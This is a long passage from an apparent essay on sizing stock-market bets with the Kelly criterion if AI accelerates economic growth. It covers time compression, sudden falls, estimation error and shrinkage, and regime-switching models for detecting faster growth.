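Suppose AI makes everything in the economy happen ten times faster, so that each calendar year contains a decade's worth of profits, news and price changes. The average excess return on shares rises from 4% to 40% a year. If one year's surprises don't predict the next year's, variance also adds up over time, so s² rises tenfold, from 0.04 to 0.4. Volatility is the square root of variance, so it rises only from 20% to 63%.

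The best f is still 0.4 / 0.4 = 1. Haghani and Dewey use the same reasoning to explain why someone who flips a coin 300 times in half an hour should bet the same fraction as someone who flips it once a year for thirty years. Samuelson also showed that, under certain conditions, investors should hold the same fraction in shares whatever their horizon, according to The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?*. Speeding up the economy resembles lengthening the horizon, since both give the investor more rounds of the same bet.

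The answer is very different if returns and variance don't speed up together.

| What rises tenfold | m | s | Best f | Growth above cash at the best f | Growth above cash if f stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 20% | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Both m and s² | 40% | 63% | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Only m | 40% | 20% | 10 | 200% | 38% |
| Only s² | 4% | 63% | 0.1 | 0.2% | −16% |

The case in which only m rises probably couldn't last. If shares offered 40% more than cash at ordinary risk, investors would rush to buy them, and the higher price would reduce later returns. An investor holding ten times their wealth in shares would also lose everything in a 10% fall.

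The case in which only s² rises is more plausible and more dangerous. It could happen if AI disrupted existing companies while new companies or landowners took most of the gains. Someone who kept all their money in shares would typically fall behind cash by 16% a year, even though shares still had the higher average return. It is also possible that m would rise, but by less than s². If m rose fivefold and s² rose tenfold, the best f would be 0.5. An investor who expects much faster growth therefore has reason to buy more shares only if they expect m to rise proportionally more than s².

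When both rise together, the chance of ever suffering a given loss also stays the same, because m and s cancel out of Thorp's formula. But the loss arrives ten times sooner. The table shows the chance of losing half relative to cash at some point within a given period.

| Bet and speed | 1 year | 10 years | 30 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly, ordinary speed | 0.04% | 19% | 35% | 50% |
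| Full Kelly, ten times faster | 19% | 46% | 50% | 50% |
| Half Kelly, ordinary speed | under 0.01% | 0.9% | 6% | 12.5% |
| Half Kelly, ten times faster | 0.9% | 11% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The full Kelly investor's chance of losing half their wealth in the first year rises from about one in 2,700 to almost one in five. The time this investor needs for an 84% chance of beating cash also falls, from 100 years to ten.

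### What doesn't speed up

When the economy grows ten times faster, people still live at the same pace, so each year of their lives brings a decade's worth of returns and risk. Someone who won't touch their savings for thirty years benefits from 300 years' worth of returns. At full Kelly, their chance of finishing ahead of cash rises from 71% to 96%. Someone who plans to buy a house next year takes on a decade's worth of risk, and their chance of being at least 20% behind cash when they need the money rises from 11% to 25%. The formula gives the same bet for both people because it ignores spending along the way, so anyone with bills to pay soon has a reason to hold less in shares than it suggests.

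Many agreements also run on calendar time. If employers review pay once a year, workers could go through ten years' worth of price and job changes before their next rise. A business with a one-year loan would have to refinance after a decade's worth of market movements. A private fund that keeps investors' money for ten years would, in effect, keep it for a century. Bankruptcy courts may take two years to decide who owns what, while the disputed assets gain or lose value at ten times the usual speed.

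Even short delays become risky. US share trades settle one business day after the sale. The standard deviation of one day's price change is about 1.3% at a yearly volatility of 20%, and about 4% if everything happens ten times faster. Over the three days a broker might give a borrower to find more cash, the standard deviation rises from about 2% to about 7%.

During each of these delays, investors can't adjust their portfolios. The formulas above assume that they can trade constantly, so that an investor who has borrowed can sell a little after every small fall and never run out of money. Liu, Longstaff and Pan (2002) point out in *Dynamic Asset Allocation With Event Risk* that being unable to trade for a while has the same effect on wealth as a sudden jump in prices.

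### Why sudden falls limit borrowing

If an investor holds f times their wealth in shares, and the shares fall by a fraction L before they can sell, they are left with 1 − f × L of their wealth. They have something left only if f is less than 1/L. A possible fall of 25% limits them to less than four times their wealth in shares, a fall of 50% to less than twice, and a fall of 90% to less than 1.1 times. Liu and colleagues advise staying below this limit, and prove that it holds for all the investors in their model, even those with very little risk aversion, however rare the fall.

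The best bet is usually well below this limit. Liu and colleagues used the longest record of US share returns they could find, from 1802 to 2000. Eight months had falls of 20% or more, averaging about 25%, so they modelled a sudden fall of 25% every 25 years on average. For an investor with a gamma of 2, the best holding was 2.3 times wealth without such falls and 1.9 times with them. It was slightly higher, at 2.0, when volatility also jumped after a fall, because their model assumes that investors earn higher returns in volatile times.

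In the standard example, suppose shares fall by 50% once every fifty years on average, while the average excess return stays at 4% and ordinary volatility at 20%. The best f for a Kelly investor then drops from 1 to about 0.8. If everything speeds up tenfold, and the falls become ten times as frequent but no larger, the best f stays the same, but the investor goes through a fall every five years on average.

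Borrowers also find it hard to recover after a sudden fall in prices. The Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 23% on one day in October 1987. Thorp calculates that an investor who started such a day with shares worth twice their wealth would have ended it with shares worth 2.85 times what was left. They would have lost 46% of their money, and another fall of the same size would take an even larger share of the rest unless they first sold shares at the low price.

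Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017) think this way of treating rare disasters is too strict. In *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative*, they describe a bet that almost always wins $1 for each dollar staked but very occasionally loses $100. However unlikely the loss is, the Kelly rule never lets the bettor stake more than 1% of their wealth, because it treats losing everything as infinitely bad. If the chance of the loss is one in a thousand, a bettor who judges by fifty past bets has a 95% chance of seeing no loss, and would then stake everything. Hsieh and colleagues think this is often closer to common sense.

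Their point is good for extremely unlikely disasters, since people accept tiny risks of ruin every time they drive a car. It is much weaker for the stock market, where large sudden falls have happened several times, and weaker still if the economy speeds up. A loss that now has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year would then come about once a century, and investors would see little sign of it in a calm record from the slower economy.

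The limit also gets tighter if markets still close for months at a time, as the New York Stock Exchange did in 1914. At a yearly volatility of 20%, a four-month return two standard deviations below the median is a fall of about 21%, which caps holdings at 4.8 times wealth. If everything happens ten times faster, the same closure could bring a fall of about 52%, and the cap drops to 1.9. An investor who hasn't borrowed would lose a lot of money but would still own shares when the market reopened.

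## How large a bet should be when the odds are uncertain

The Kelly rule sizes a bet using the average excess return on shares, which investors can only estimate. A wrong estimate leads to a bet of the wrong size, which can cancel all the growth that the rule would otherwise produce. Investors usually respond by betting less, and they can use simple statistics to work out how much less. A bet on a growth acceleration is harder to size because no stock market has a record of one, so investors have to rely on forecasts.

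### How little past returns reveal

The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the truth. For an average return measured over T years, it is s/√T, where s is the volatility. In the standard example, with an average excess return of 4% and a volatility of 20%, the standard error is 20 percentage points after one year, 4 points after 25 years and 2 points after 100 years. Even a century of returns that average 4% is compatible with a true average from about 0% to 8%.

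Checking prices more often doesn't give a better estimate of an investment's growth rate, because growth over a year depends only on the first and last prices. Volatility is much easier to measure, since one year of daily prices gives it to within about a percentage point.

Hsieh and colleagues calculated a Kelly bet of 82% of wealth from 110,000 consecutive price changes in Apple's shares on 2 December 2015. But those prices cover less than five hours, and the standard error of the estimate works out at about 21 times the investor's wealth, so the same method could easily have produced a huge bet against Apple.

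### What a bet of the wrong size costs

The Kelly fraction f* is m / s², where m is the average excess return. If an investor holds a fraction f of their wealth in shares instead, the formula for growth above cash implies that

growth lost = s² × (f − f*)² / 2

Doubling the error therefore quadruples the loss. *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* (Sharma, 2026) proves that this also holds when returns and volatility change over time.

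An investor who puts an estimated average return into the Kelly formula gets a bet with a standard error of 1/(s√T), where s is volatility and T is the number of years of data. Putting the square of this error into the formula for lost growth gives an average loss of 1/(2T) a year, which depends only on the length of the record because volatility cancels out. With 100 years of data, the loss is 0.5 percentage points a year, a quarter of the 2% that Kelly betting should earn in the standard example. With 25 years, the loss is 2 points, equal to the entire gain.

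Each extra asset whose average return has to be estimated costs another 1/(2T) a year, where T is the number of years of data. Choosing among ten assets on 25 years of data would cost about 20 percentage points of return a year, far more than most investors could hope to gain. *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty* (Kan and Zhou, 2007) shows that investors who have to estimate average returns do better if they also hold the mix of assets with the lowest estimated risk, because choosing that mix doesn't require those estimates.

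Overestimating the odds is more dangerous than underestimating them. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) models a bettor who applies the Kelly rule to their own estimate of the probability. With the coin that lands on heads 60% of the time, someone who thinks it is fair doesn't bet and misses growth of 2% per flip. Someone who thinks heads has a 70% chance bets 40% of their money and gains nothing, and someone who thinks it has an 80% chance bets 60% and typically loses about 8% per flip.

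### Shrinking the estimate

Suppose an investor bets only a fraction c of what the raw estimate suggests. Growth above cash is then, on average,

c × m² / s² − c² × (m² + s²/T) / (2 × s²)

which is highest when

c = m² / (m² + s²/T)

The error variance, s²/T, is the square of the standard error. The signal variance, m², measures how far true average returns typically are from zero. If the two are equal, the investor should halve the estimate. The table applies this to the standard example.

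| Years of returns | Standard error | Growth with full Kelly on the raw estimate | Best fraction c | Growth at that fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 points | −3.0% | 0.29 | 0.6% |
| 25 | 4.0 points | 0% | 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 1.0% | 0.67 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 2.0 points | 1.5% | 0.8 | 1.6% |

Li (2026) derives the same factor in *The Axiomatic Trader* for investors choosing among many strategies whose true returns are scattered around zero. In Li's model, the error variance grows in proportion to the number of quantities an investor fits to the data. Fitting four quantities to 100 years of returns therefore gives the same error variance as fitting one to 25 years, and in both cases the investor should bet at most half Kelly.

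Baker and McHale also recommend smaller bets in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* (2013). They tested several ways of estimating how much to cut the bet, using simulations and tennis betting records, and the smaller bets did better than the raw Kelly rule. A commenter on *never go full kelly*, a LessWrong forum post, points out that their argument doesn't support betting a constant fraction of the Kelly bet, such as half. The fraction should rise as evidence accumulates, as it does in the table.

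The formula requires the true average m, which the investor is trying to estimate. Rising and Wyner (2012), in *Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators*, use the measured average instead. They also simplify the cut to s² / (T × m²), which is accurate only for long records. With 100 years of data it gives a cut of 25%, close to the correct 20%, but with 25 years it gives 100% instead of the correct 50%.

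An investor can also start from a reasonable belief and update it with new data. Suppose an investor expects an excess return of 3%, give or take 2 points, and then sees shares beat cash by 15% a year during a five-year AI boom. The standard error of the five-year average is about 9 points, so the boom should get a weight of only 5%. The new estimate is 3.6%, and the Kelly bet rises from 75% to 89% of wealth. An investor who relied only on the boom's returns would borrow to hold 3.75 times their wealth in shares.

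### Correcting once, not twice

Betting half Kelly on a raw estimate of 4% is the same as betting full Kelly on a corrected estimate of 2%. Rising and Wyner prove this equivalence for any fraction and any number of assets, and argue that fractional Kelly works well in practice mainly because it reduces estimation error. In their simulations of portfolios of 25 large US stocks, investors who shrank their estimates of average returns lost much less growth than those who used raw averages, even though they also had to estimate the volatilities and correlations, which the investors using raw averages knew.

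Professional gamblers have long bet only part of the Kelly amount. Bill Benter, who made a fortune betting on horse races, did so to make his results less sensitive to errors, according to *KellyBench* (2026).

Li warns against correcting for uncertainty twice. An investor with 25 years of data who shrinks the estimate from 4% to 2%, and then bets half Kelly because the estimate is uncertain, holds a quarter of their wealth in shares. Their average growth above cash falls from 1% to 0.75%. Cutting the bet again for a different reason is fine. An investor with a gamma of 2 should halve the corrected bet because they dislike risk, and would do the same if they knew the odds exactly.

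Hakobyan and Lototsky describe another error, found by Han, Yu and Mathew. The Kelly rule divides by the variance, so underestimating the variance raises the bet more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Bets based on raw estimates are therefore too large on average, by about 9% when the variance is estimated from 25 yearly returns and by much less with daily data.

### A single bet on a growth acceleration

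Suppose an asset gains 500% if growth accelerates and loses half its value otherwise. It might be a fund of AI companies or of power plants. For an investor who cares about the logarithm of wealth, the best share of wealth to put in it is

f = p / 0.5 − (1 − p) / 5

where p is the probability of a growth acceleration. This follows from the general formula in Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, if cash earns nothing. The answer is 2% of wealth if p is 10%, 24% if p is 20% and 46% if p is 30%. Below about 9%, the best bet is nothing. Each extra percentage point of probability adds 2.2 points to the bet, so two people with fairly similar forecasts can sensibly hold very different portfolios.

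Forecast errors matter a great deal. The table shows, for each bet, the certain gain or loss that this investor would consider equally good.

| Share of wealth invested | True probability 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0% | +1.1% | +2.2% |
| 12% | −0.9% | +4.6% | +10.3% |
| 24% | −3.6% | +5.7% | +15.8% |
| 46% | −10.9% | +3.0% | +19.1% |

An investor who believes the probability is 20% but invests only 12% gives up about a fifth of the benefit if they are right, and loses much less if the true figure is 10%.

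Doubt about the probability isn't a reason to bet less if the forecast already includes it. Someone who thinks 10% and 30% are equally likely should bet as if the probability were 20%, because for any bet size, the expected growth rate of wealth at 20% is the average of the rates at 10% and 30%. The reason to bet less is that people's forecasts are often too extreme. Someone who hears a persuasive argument and jumps to 30% may not have allowed for how often persuasive arguments turn out to be wrong.

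The assumed payoffs matter as much as the probability. If p is 20% but the asset loses 90% when growth stays normal, the best bet falls from 24% to 6%. If the asset still loses half but gains only 200% in a growth acceleration, the best bet is zero. The best bet also depends on how much the investor dislikes risk. With the original payoffs and a gamma of 2, the best bets at the three probabilities are 1%, 10% and 18%.

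The shortcut of dividing the average return by the variance gives bets of 2%, 12% and 18% at the three probabilities. The last two are much too small for an investor with a gamma of 1. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) warns that the shortcut can be far from the best bet when possible gains or losses are large.

### When your forecast differs from the market's

The asset breaks even on average if the chance of a growth acceleration is one in eleven, or 9.1%. If investors cared only about average returns, the asset's price would imply that they put the chance at 9.1%. Someone who forecasts 30% has to decide how far to trust their own forecast over the market's.

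Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that fractional Kelly answers this question too. Betting a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is the same as betting the full amount on

λ × own forecast + (1 − λ) × market's probability

With λ, the weight on the bettor's own belief, at one half, the combined forecast is 19.5% and the bet is 23% of wealth, half of 46%. If the bettor's belief rests on t past observations and the market's on t′, the right value of λ is t / (t + t′). An investor who has seen a quarter as much evidence as the market should use a λ of 0.2. The combined forecast is then 13.3% and the bet is about 9% of wealth.

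There is a good argument for giving one's own forecast zero weight. If all traders are rational, the market price already reflects what each of them knows, so a gap between the price and one's own forecast is evidence that the forecast is wrong. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that people trade anyway.

They also simulated a market to show why its price can be trustworthy. A hundred traders, each with the same amount of money and a fixed belief chosen at random, bet repeatedly on an event with a 50% chance. The price soon followed the observed frequency very closely, because money moved from inaccurate traders to accurate ones. Nobody has become rich by repeatedly forecasting growth accelerations correctly, so the market price may deserve less weight here than it does for horse races.

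The implied probability may also be too high or too low. In Chen's model of displacement, households overpay for AI shares because they want insurance against losing out to AI, which would make the implied probability too high. If the asset instead paid most when everyone was already rich, investors would want a discount, and the implied probability would be too low.

Hubáček and Šír (2020) prove in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* that a forecaster less accurate than the market can still profit if their errors differ enough from the market's, because they can choose which trades to make. But they still need to size their bets carefully. Suppose the true probability of an event is 20%, the market's price implies 15%, and a trader believes 40%. The trader is further from the truth than the market but on the right side, so a small bet makes money on average. A full Kelly bet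 sized as if 40% were correct is about five times as large as it would be at the true 20%, and repeating it would shrink the trader's wealth by about 8% per bet over the long run.

### Learning while betting

Investors can also start with a rough belief about the odds and revise it as results come in. Browne and Whitt (1996), in *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion*, found the best way to bet under this approach for someone who wants to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. At each step, the bettor averages the odds they still consider possible, weighting each by how likely it now seems, and bets the Kelly amount for that average.

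A gambler who knows nothing about a coin, and thinks every probability of heads is equally likely, bets nothing on the first flip. After six heads in ten flips, the gambler estimates the chance of heads at 7/12 and bets 17% of their money on the next flip. If the gambler starts with $25 and 60 of the first 100 flips are heads, they have slightly less than $25 at that point. After 300 flips with 180 heads, they have about $740, while someone who knew the odds from the start has about $10,500.

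*Adaptive strategy in Kelly's horse races model* (2022) finds the same pattern in betting on races. Bettors who learn the odds as they go lose money at first, but later their wealth grows as fast as that of someone who always knew the odds. Their early losses are smaller if they start from the bookmaker's odds instead of treating every horse as equally likely to win. An investor who is new to AI shares could start from the forecast implied by market prices and move away from it only as evidence accumulates.

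### Uncertainty that grows with the horizon

For a cautious investor who plans to hold shares for decades, uncertainty about the average return is a bigger problem. Good and bad years partly cancel out over time, but a wrong average is the same mistake every year. If e is the standard error of the average, the variance of the total return over H years is H × s² + H² × e². The second term grows with the square of the horizon. An investor who keeps a fixed share f of their wealth in shares for the whole period, without revising their estimate, should choose

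f = m / (gamma × s² + (gamma − 1) × H × e²)

With a gamma of 1, the second term disappears, so the horizon doesn't matter. The table uses a gamma of 4. At that value, the best holding would be 25% at any horizon if the average return were known.

| Horizon | Standard error of 2 points | Standard error of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 24% |
| 30 years | 20% | 13% |
| 30 years, with everything ten times faster | 8% | 2.5% |

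The last row is an exception to the earlier result that time compression leaves the best bet unchanged. Thirty fast years contain 300 ordinary years' worth of returns, so an error in the estimated average return compounds for much longer.

Economists disagree about how strong this effect is. *Investing for the Long Run When Returns Are Predictable* (Barberis, 2000) finds that share returns are partly predictable, which makes long-run returns less uncertain. Investors with long horizons should therefore hold much more in shares than those with short horizons, though less than if they ignored estimation error. *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?* (Pástor and Stambaugh, 2012) concludes from two centuries of US data that uncertainty more than cancels the benefit of predictability. Both studies assume that the future economy will resemble the past one, so they probably understate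 how uncertain returns would be after growth accelerated.

### Rules that prepare for the worst

Investors who don't trust any single estimate can choose the bet that would do best under the worst plausible odds. *Online Learning in Betting Markets* (2024) lists this approach, a "distributionally robust" version of the Kelly rule, among the remedies researchers have proposed.

A simple version assumes that the true average is one standard error below the estimate. With 100 years of data, an estimate of 4% becomes 2%, and the investor holds half their wealth in shares. Compared with full Kelly, this adds half a point of growth a year if the true average is 2% and loses half a point if it is 4%. With only 25 years of data, the assumed average is zero, so the investor holds no shares and gives up two points of growth a year if the true average is 4%.

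Li's rule is stricter. The investor sets a limit on how much more common any type of past period could be in the future. If the limit is four times, the worst case is a future that resembles the worst 25% of past periods. When returns follow a bell curve, the investor reduces the estimated return by 1.27 times the standard deviation of returns across past periods. In the standard example, ten-year averages have a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so an estimate of 4% becomes −4% and the investor holds no shares. Part of that variation is luck, but Li includes it to be safe. Li concludes that "seventy years of one index is not a research programme" and that investors need evidence from many assets. Investors cannot learn from data how different the future might be, so the number four is a judgement.

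Lillo and colleagues propose using options, rather than making a smaller bet, to guard against wrong estimates. In one example, a share either rises by 50% or falls by a third each period, with equal chances, while cash earns 5%. The best holding in the share is 20% of wealth. An investor who wrongly believes the share could triple or fall by two-thirds holds 46%, and grows more slowly than someone who keeps everything in cash. Adding put options, which give the right to sell the share at a fixed price, changes nothing if the investor's estimates are correct. If they are wrong, some mixes of shares and options do better than shares alone when the share moves more than expected, and others do better when it moves less. Lillo and colleagues find that a combination of these mixes is robust to both errors in the long run.

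This would be hard to copy in practice. The extra profit comes from the model pricing options using the investor's mistaken estimate, whereas real option prices reflect what other traders expect. The example also covers errors about how much the share moves, not errors about its average return, which are usually larger and harder to correct.

### When Kelly bets are too small

Protecting against every conceivable loss can also make a bet too small. Hsieh and colleagues consider a bet whose return follows a bell curve with an average of 400% and a standard deviation of 100%. It loses money only about once in 30,000 tries. In theory a bell curve allows losses of any size, so any bet could bankrupt the bettor, and the best bet under the Kelly rule is zero. When they drew a million returns from the same curve and applied the rule to those, the best bet was about 90% of wealth.

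This problem mostly affects people who borrow to invest or who bet on prices falling, since someone who buys shares with their own money can't lose more than they paid.

Relying only on past data can also make a bet too small. Someone who finds no growth accelerations in the past century of stock market records may conclude that the probability is zero and never buy the asset that gains 500%. The ignorant gambler's learning rule avoids this by giving a small probability even to events that haven't happened yet. But that probability depends heavily on the starting belief, and a century without a growth acceleration can't settle what AI might do.

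### Whether faster markets also teach faster

If everything in the economy happens ten times faster, each calendar year contains ten years' worth of evidence, and an investor would need 2.5 years instead of 25 to learn enough to trust half of a measured average. But returns and variance might not speed up together. The best fraction to trust reaches one half after s²/m² years, so the time needed differs greatly across the four cases.

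| What rises tenfold | Average excess return | Volatility | Time until an investor should trust half the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 20% | 25 years |
| Both average return and variance | 40% | 63% | 2.5 years |
| Only average return | 40% | 20% | 3 months |
| Only variance | 4% | 63% | 250 years |

In the last case, investors would see enormous price movements but learn almost nothing about the average return. The best holding of shares in this case is only a tenth of wealth, so someone who kept their old portfolio while waiting for evidence could lose a lot of money.

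Faster learning also depends on the new pattern lasting. If growth, competition and government policy all change every year or two, old observations become outdated about as quickly as new ones arrive. More frequent trading wouldn't help, as the Apple example showed. Investors also see a one-off jump in prices only after it has happened, so they can't learn from it in time to profit.

Even in the favourable case, an investor who holds only cash until they have enough evidence misses a large gain. If average returns and variance both rise tenfold, someone with all their money in shares typically ends up 65% ahead of cash after 2.5 years, the same lead they would have after 25 years in an ordinary stock market.

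## Telling whether growth has really changed

An investor who plans to change portfolio once growth accelerates first has to notice the acceleration. Output fluctuates from quarter to quarter, and agencies publish the statistics late and then revise them. Statistical models can use these noisy figures to estimate the probability that the economy has entered a new regime, a period in which growth, returns and volatility follow one stable pattern. The models work well for recessions, which recur, but an acceleration on the scale considered here would have no precedent in their data.

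### How a regime-switching model works

James Hamilton introduced the standard method in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (1989). He assumed that output grows at one average rate in good times and another in recessions, and that nobody observes the switch between them. Researchers instead use the growth figures to estimate how likely each state is. Hamilton applied the model to US output since the Second World War and found that the economy repeatedly had periods of negative growth, and that a typical recession permanently lowered output by 3%.

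Whenever a new figure comes out, the calculation, known as a filter, first allows for the chance that the economy has switched states since the last figure. It then compares how probable the new figure would be in each state.

Suppose ordinary growth averages 0.5% a quarter (about 2% a year) and fast growth averages 2% a quarter (about 8% a year). In both states the quarterly figures scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. The chance of switching to fast growth is 1% a quarter, and fast growth, once it starts, lasts. If P is the latest probability of fast growth, the first step raises it to

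P + 0.01 × (1 − P)

The second step is easiest in odds, the probability of fast growth divided by the probability of ordinary growth. A reading of g percent multiplies the odds by

e^(2.67 × (g − 1.25))

The 1.25 is the midpoint between the two averages, and the 2.67 is the gap between them (1.5) divided by the variance (0.75 × 0.75). A reading above 1.25% raises the odds, and one below it lowers them.

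If an investor is sure that growth is still ordinary, P starts at zero. The first step raises it to 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. A reading of 2% is 7.4 times as likely under fast growth as under ordinary growth, so the odds become 7.4 to 99 and P rises to 7%. A second reading of 2% raises P to 39%, and a third raises it to 83%. The table shows how much these results depend on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | After 1 reading of 2% | 2 readings | 3 readings | 4 readings |
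|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 39% | 83% | 97% |
| Chance of switching is 0.1% a quarter | 1% | 6% | 32% | 78% |
| Agency later revises each reading to 1.8% | 4% | 19% | 52% | 83% |
| Figures scatter twice as widely in fast growth | 4% | 15% | 41% | 72% |

People who disagree tenfold about the chance of a switch end up only about one quarter apart, so the starting belief matters less than it seems. The last row is close to a fourfold compression of time, in which growth rises from 0.5% to 2% and the variance also quadruples, making each reading weaker evidence of a switch.

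A single strong quarter is weak evidence that growth has really changed. Under ordinary growth, a quarter of 2% or more occurs by chance about once every eleven years. After three quarters of 2%, one ordinary quarter of 0.5% would cut the probability that growth has changed from 83% to 40%.

### Late and revised figures

Hamilton's approach has a good record with recessions. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) reports that a simple two-state model, given only output figures, reproduces the average growth rates and persistence of the official US recession dates. The model also tracked those dates well when it used only the data available at the time. Since 2005 Hamilton has published the model's recession probabilities every quarter without revising them. He waits for one more quarter of data before judging each quarter, which makes his estimates more reliable but later.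 The official dates take longer to appear, between 4 and 21 months.

The first estimate of US output comes out about a month after each quarter ends. If growth rose to 2% a quarter on 1 January, an investor would see the third reading of 2% at the end of October, when output would already be about 7% larger. At that rate the economy would double in a little under nine years, so the ten-month wait would be about a tenth of the doubling time. If growth jumped to 30% a year instead, the first reading would be close to 7%, which would be enough by itself to show the change. The investor would still have to wait four months for that reading, and the economy would double in 2.6 years, so the wait would be an eighth of the doubling time.

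Revisions can change the result a lot. The two estimates of US growth for the third quarter of 2026 are annual rates of 3.4% and 4.3%, or 0.84% and 1.06% for the quarter. The filter divides the odds of fast growth by 3 using the lower estimate, and by only 1.7 using the higher one. Both are evidence against growth of 8% a year, even though 4.3% is a very good quarter for the United States.

The example filter also easily gives false alarms, because it assumes that extreme readings almost never happen. In the third quarter of 2020, US output rebounded by about 7.4% as businesses reopened after the pandemic lockdowns. That one reading would push the filter's probability of fast growth above 99.99%, and it would take six ordinary quarters to bring it back below 50%. A person would have recognized the rebound as a recovery. Anyone using such a filter needs to add a third state for rebounds or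 overrule the filter when they recognize one.

### What regime models have done for portfolios

Finance researchers apply the same method to returns instead of output. An investor can gain by holding fewer shares in states where shares do badly, if those states last long enough to recognise. Guidolin and Timmermann (2005), in *Strategic Asset Allocation and Consumption Decisions under Multivariate Regime Switching*, fitted a model to monthly US returns on small shares, large shares and ten-year government bonds from 1954 to 1999. They needed four states, which they called crash, slow growth, bull and recovery. The crash state lasts only two months on average.

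In their model, ignoring the states would hurt an investor as much as paying a yearly fee of up to 3% over short horizons and about 1.3% over ten years. Andrew Ang and Geert Bekaert, in an earlier two-state study of international shares, estimated the cost at only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. These figures assume each model is correct, so they are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of profit.

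To test the model on new data, Guidolin and Timmermann estimated it for each month from 1980 to 1999 using only earlier returns, then compared its results with those of simpler methods. The four-state model did best for investors who held their portfolio for one year or ten years, while a model without states did slightly better over one month. From 2000 to 2003, the four-state model's portfolio held about 70% in shares on average and did worse than the other methods over one-year holding periods. The calculation leaves out trading costs.

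One way to cut costs is to switch less often. Hamilton's kind of model, usually called a hidden Markov model when applied to daily returns, can switch many times a year. A statistical jump model sorts days into a good and a bad group by recent returns and losses, and adds a fixed penalty for every change of group. Shu, Yu and Mulvey (2024), in *Downside Risk Reduction Using Regime-Switching Signals*, found that on US shares the hidden Markov model switched 8.5 times a year without smoothing, while the jump model with a typical penalty switched less than once a year.

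They tested both with a simple rule that holds only shares in the good state and only cash in the bad one. The results cover 1990 to 2023, with a cost of 0.1% per trade and a one-day delay before trading.

| | Buy and hold | Hidden Markov model | Jump model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US (S&P 500), yearly return | 10.2% | 8.5% | 11.2% |
| US, largest fall | 55.2% | 28.9% | 26.6% |
| Germany (DAX), yearly return | 6.8% | 6.4% | 8.6% |
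| Germany, largest fall | 72.7% | 40.5% | 39.4% |
| Japan (Nikkei 225), yearly return | 0.8% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| Japan, largest fall | 79.1% | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The smaller falls are more convincing than the extra return, because they appear in all three countries under both models. With a two-week delay before trading, the jump model's German return drops to 5.9%, below that of buying and holding. Its US return rises to 11.7%, which suggests that luck played a part, since acting on old news shouldn't help. A model that switches less than once a year also makes few independent decisions in 34 years, and much of its advantage comes from a few crashes. The test leaves out the capital gains tax that many households would owe when they sold.

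In the crash of early 2020, the jump model took about half a month to detect the fall and another half a month to detect its end. The rule avoided a loss of about 20% but missed much of the rebound. Such delays are normal because a model that reacts to the first few bad days will also react to many falls that don't last.

The same team later used machine learning to forecast the state of twelve separate assets in *Dynamic Asset Allocation with Asset-Specific Regime Forecasts* (Shu, Yu and Mulvey, 2024). The paper reports better results for three kinds of portfolio between 1991 and 2023, after costs of 0.05% per trade. The team separated forecasting from recognition partly because Hamilton-style models had been disappointing. They quote a 1999 study by Dacco and Satchell, which found that such models describe past exchange rates well but "are usually outperformed" by simpler methods in forecasting.

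Other recent tests are mixed:

- Boukardagha (2026), in *Explainable Regime-Aware Investing*, reports a Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by volatility) of 2.18, against 1.59 for equal amounts of five assets and 1.18 for US shares. But the largest fall in US shares during the test was under 15%, so it covers no crash like that of 2008. The method takes trading costs into account when choosing the portfolio but doesn't subtract them from the returns.
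- Verma, Putri and Lesupi (2025), in *Regime-Based Portfolio Allocation Using Hidden Markov Models and Reinforcement Learning*, moved money between US shares, government bonds and gold. Their three regime rules had Sharpe ratios of 0.79 to 0.83 on unseen data, even though they assumed that trading was free. Holding equal amounts of all three assets also scored 0.83.
- Supriadi and Siswoyo (2026), in *Market Regime-Based Multi-Asset Portfolio Optimization Using Nested Clustered Optimization*, added a hidden Markov model to a method for spreading money across five Indonesian assets. The total return over 56 months fell from 29.97% to 1.60%.

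Supriadi and Siswoyo blame heavy trading and a shortage of data. But at their assumed trading cost of 0.1%, the extra trading explains only about one of the 28 points lost. The shortage of data must have caused most of the loss, since the model had to estimate how five assets move together from only four to eight months of observations in each state. Their test is also weak evidence because it represents government bonds by changes in their yields instead of by the returns a holder would have earned.

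### States that have never happened before

These models estimate what a recession or a bear market looks like from earlier ones. But the 2% average for fast growth in the worked example was an assumption, and no amount of past US data could have supplied it. Hamilton's method allows a permanent switch, but the investor then has to choose the starting probability, because a state that has never occurred has no long-run frequency.

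A filter can miss a change in growth if it assumes the wrong average for the new state. Suppose growth rises to 1.2% a quarter, or almost 5% a year, more than twice the ordinary rate. Because 1.2% is just below 1.25%, the midpoint between the filter's ordinary and fast averages, each reading is slight evidence for ordinary growth. The estimated probability of fast growth never rises above about 7%, however many such quarters pass. A filter set to a fast-growth average of 1.25% does detect the change, but it needs nine readings of 1.2% to put the probability above one half. Modest accelerations are therefore much harder to confirm than explosive ones.

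In models of structural breaks, each break replaces one set of averages with another that need not resemble any earlier set. The new averages come from a distribution that describes how much averages tend to differ from one period to the next. Researchers estimate this distribution from past breaks, and investors use it to allow for future ones.

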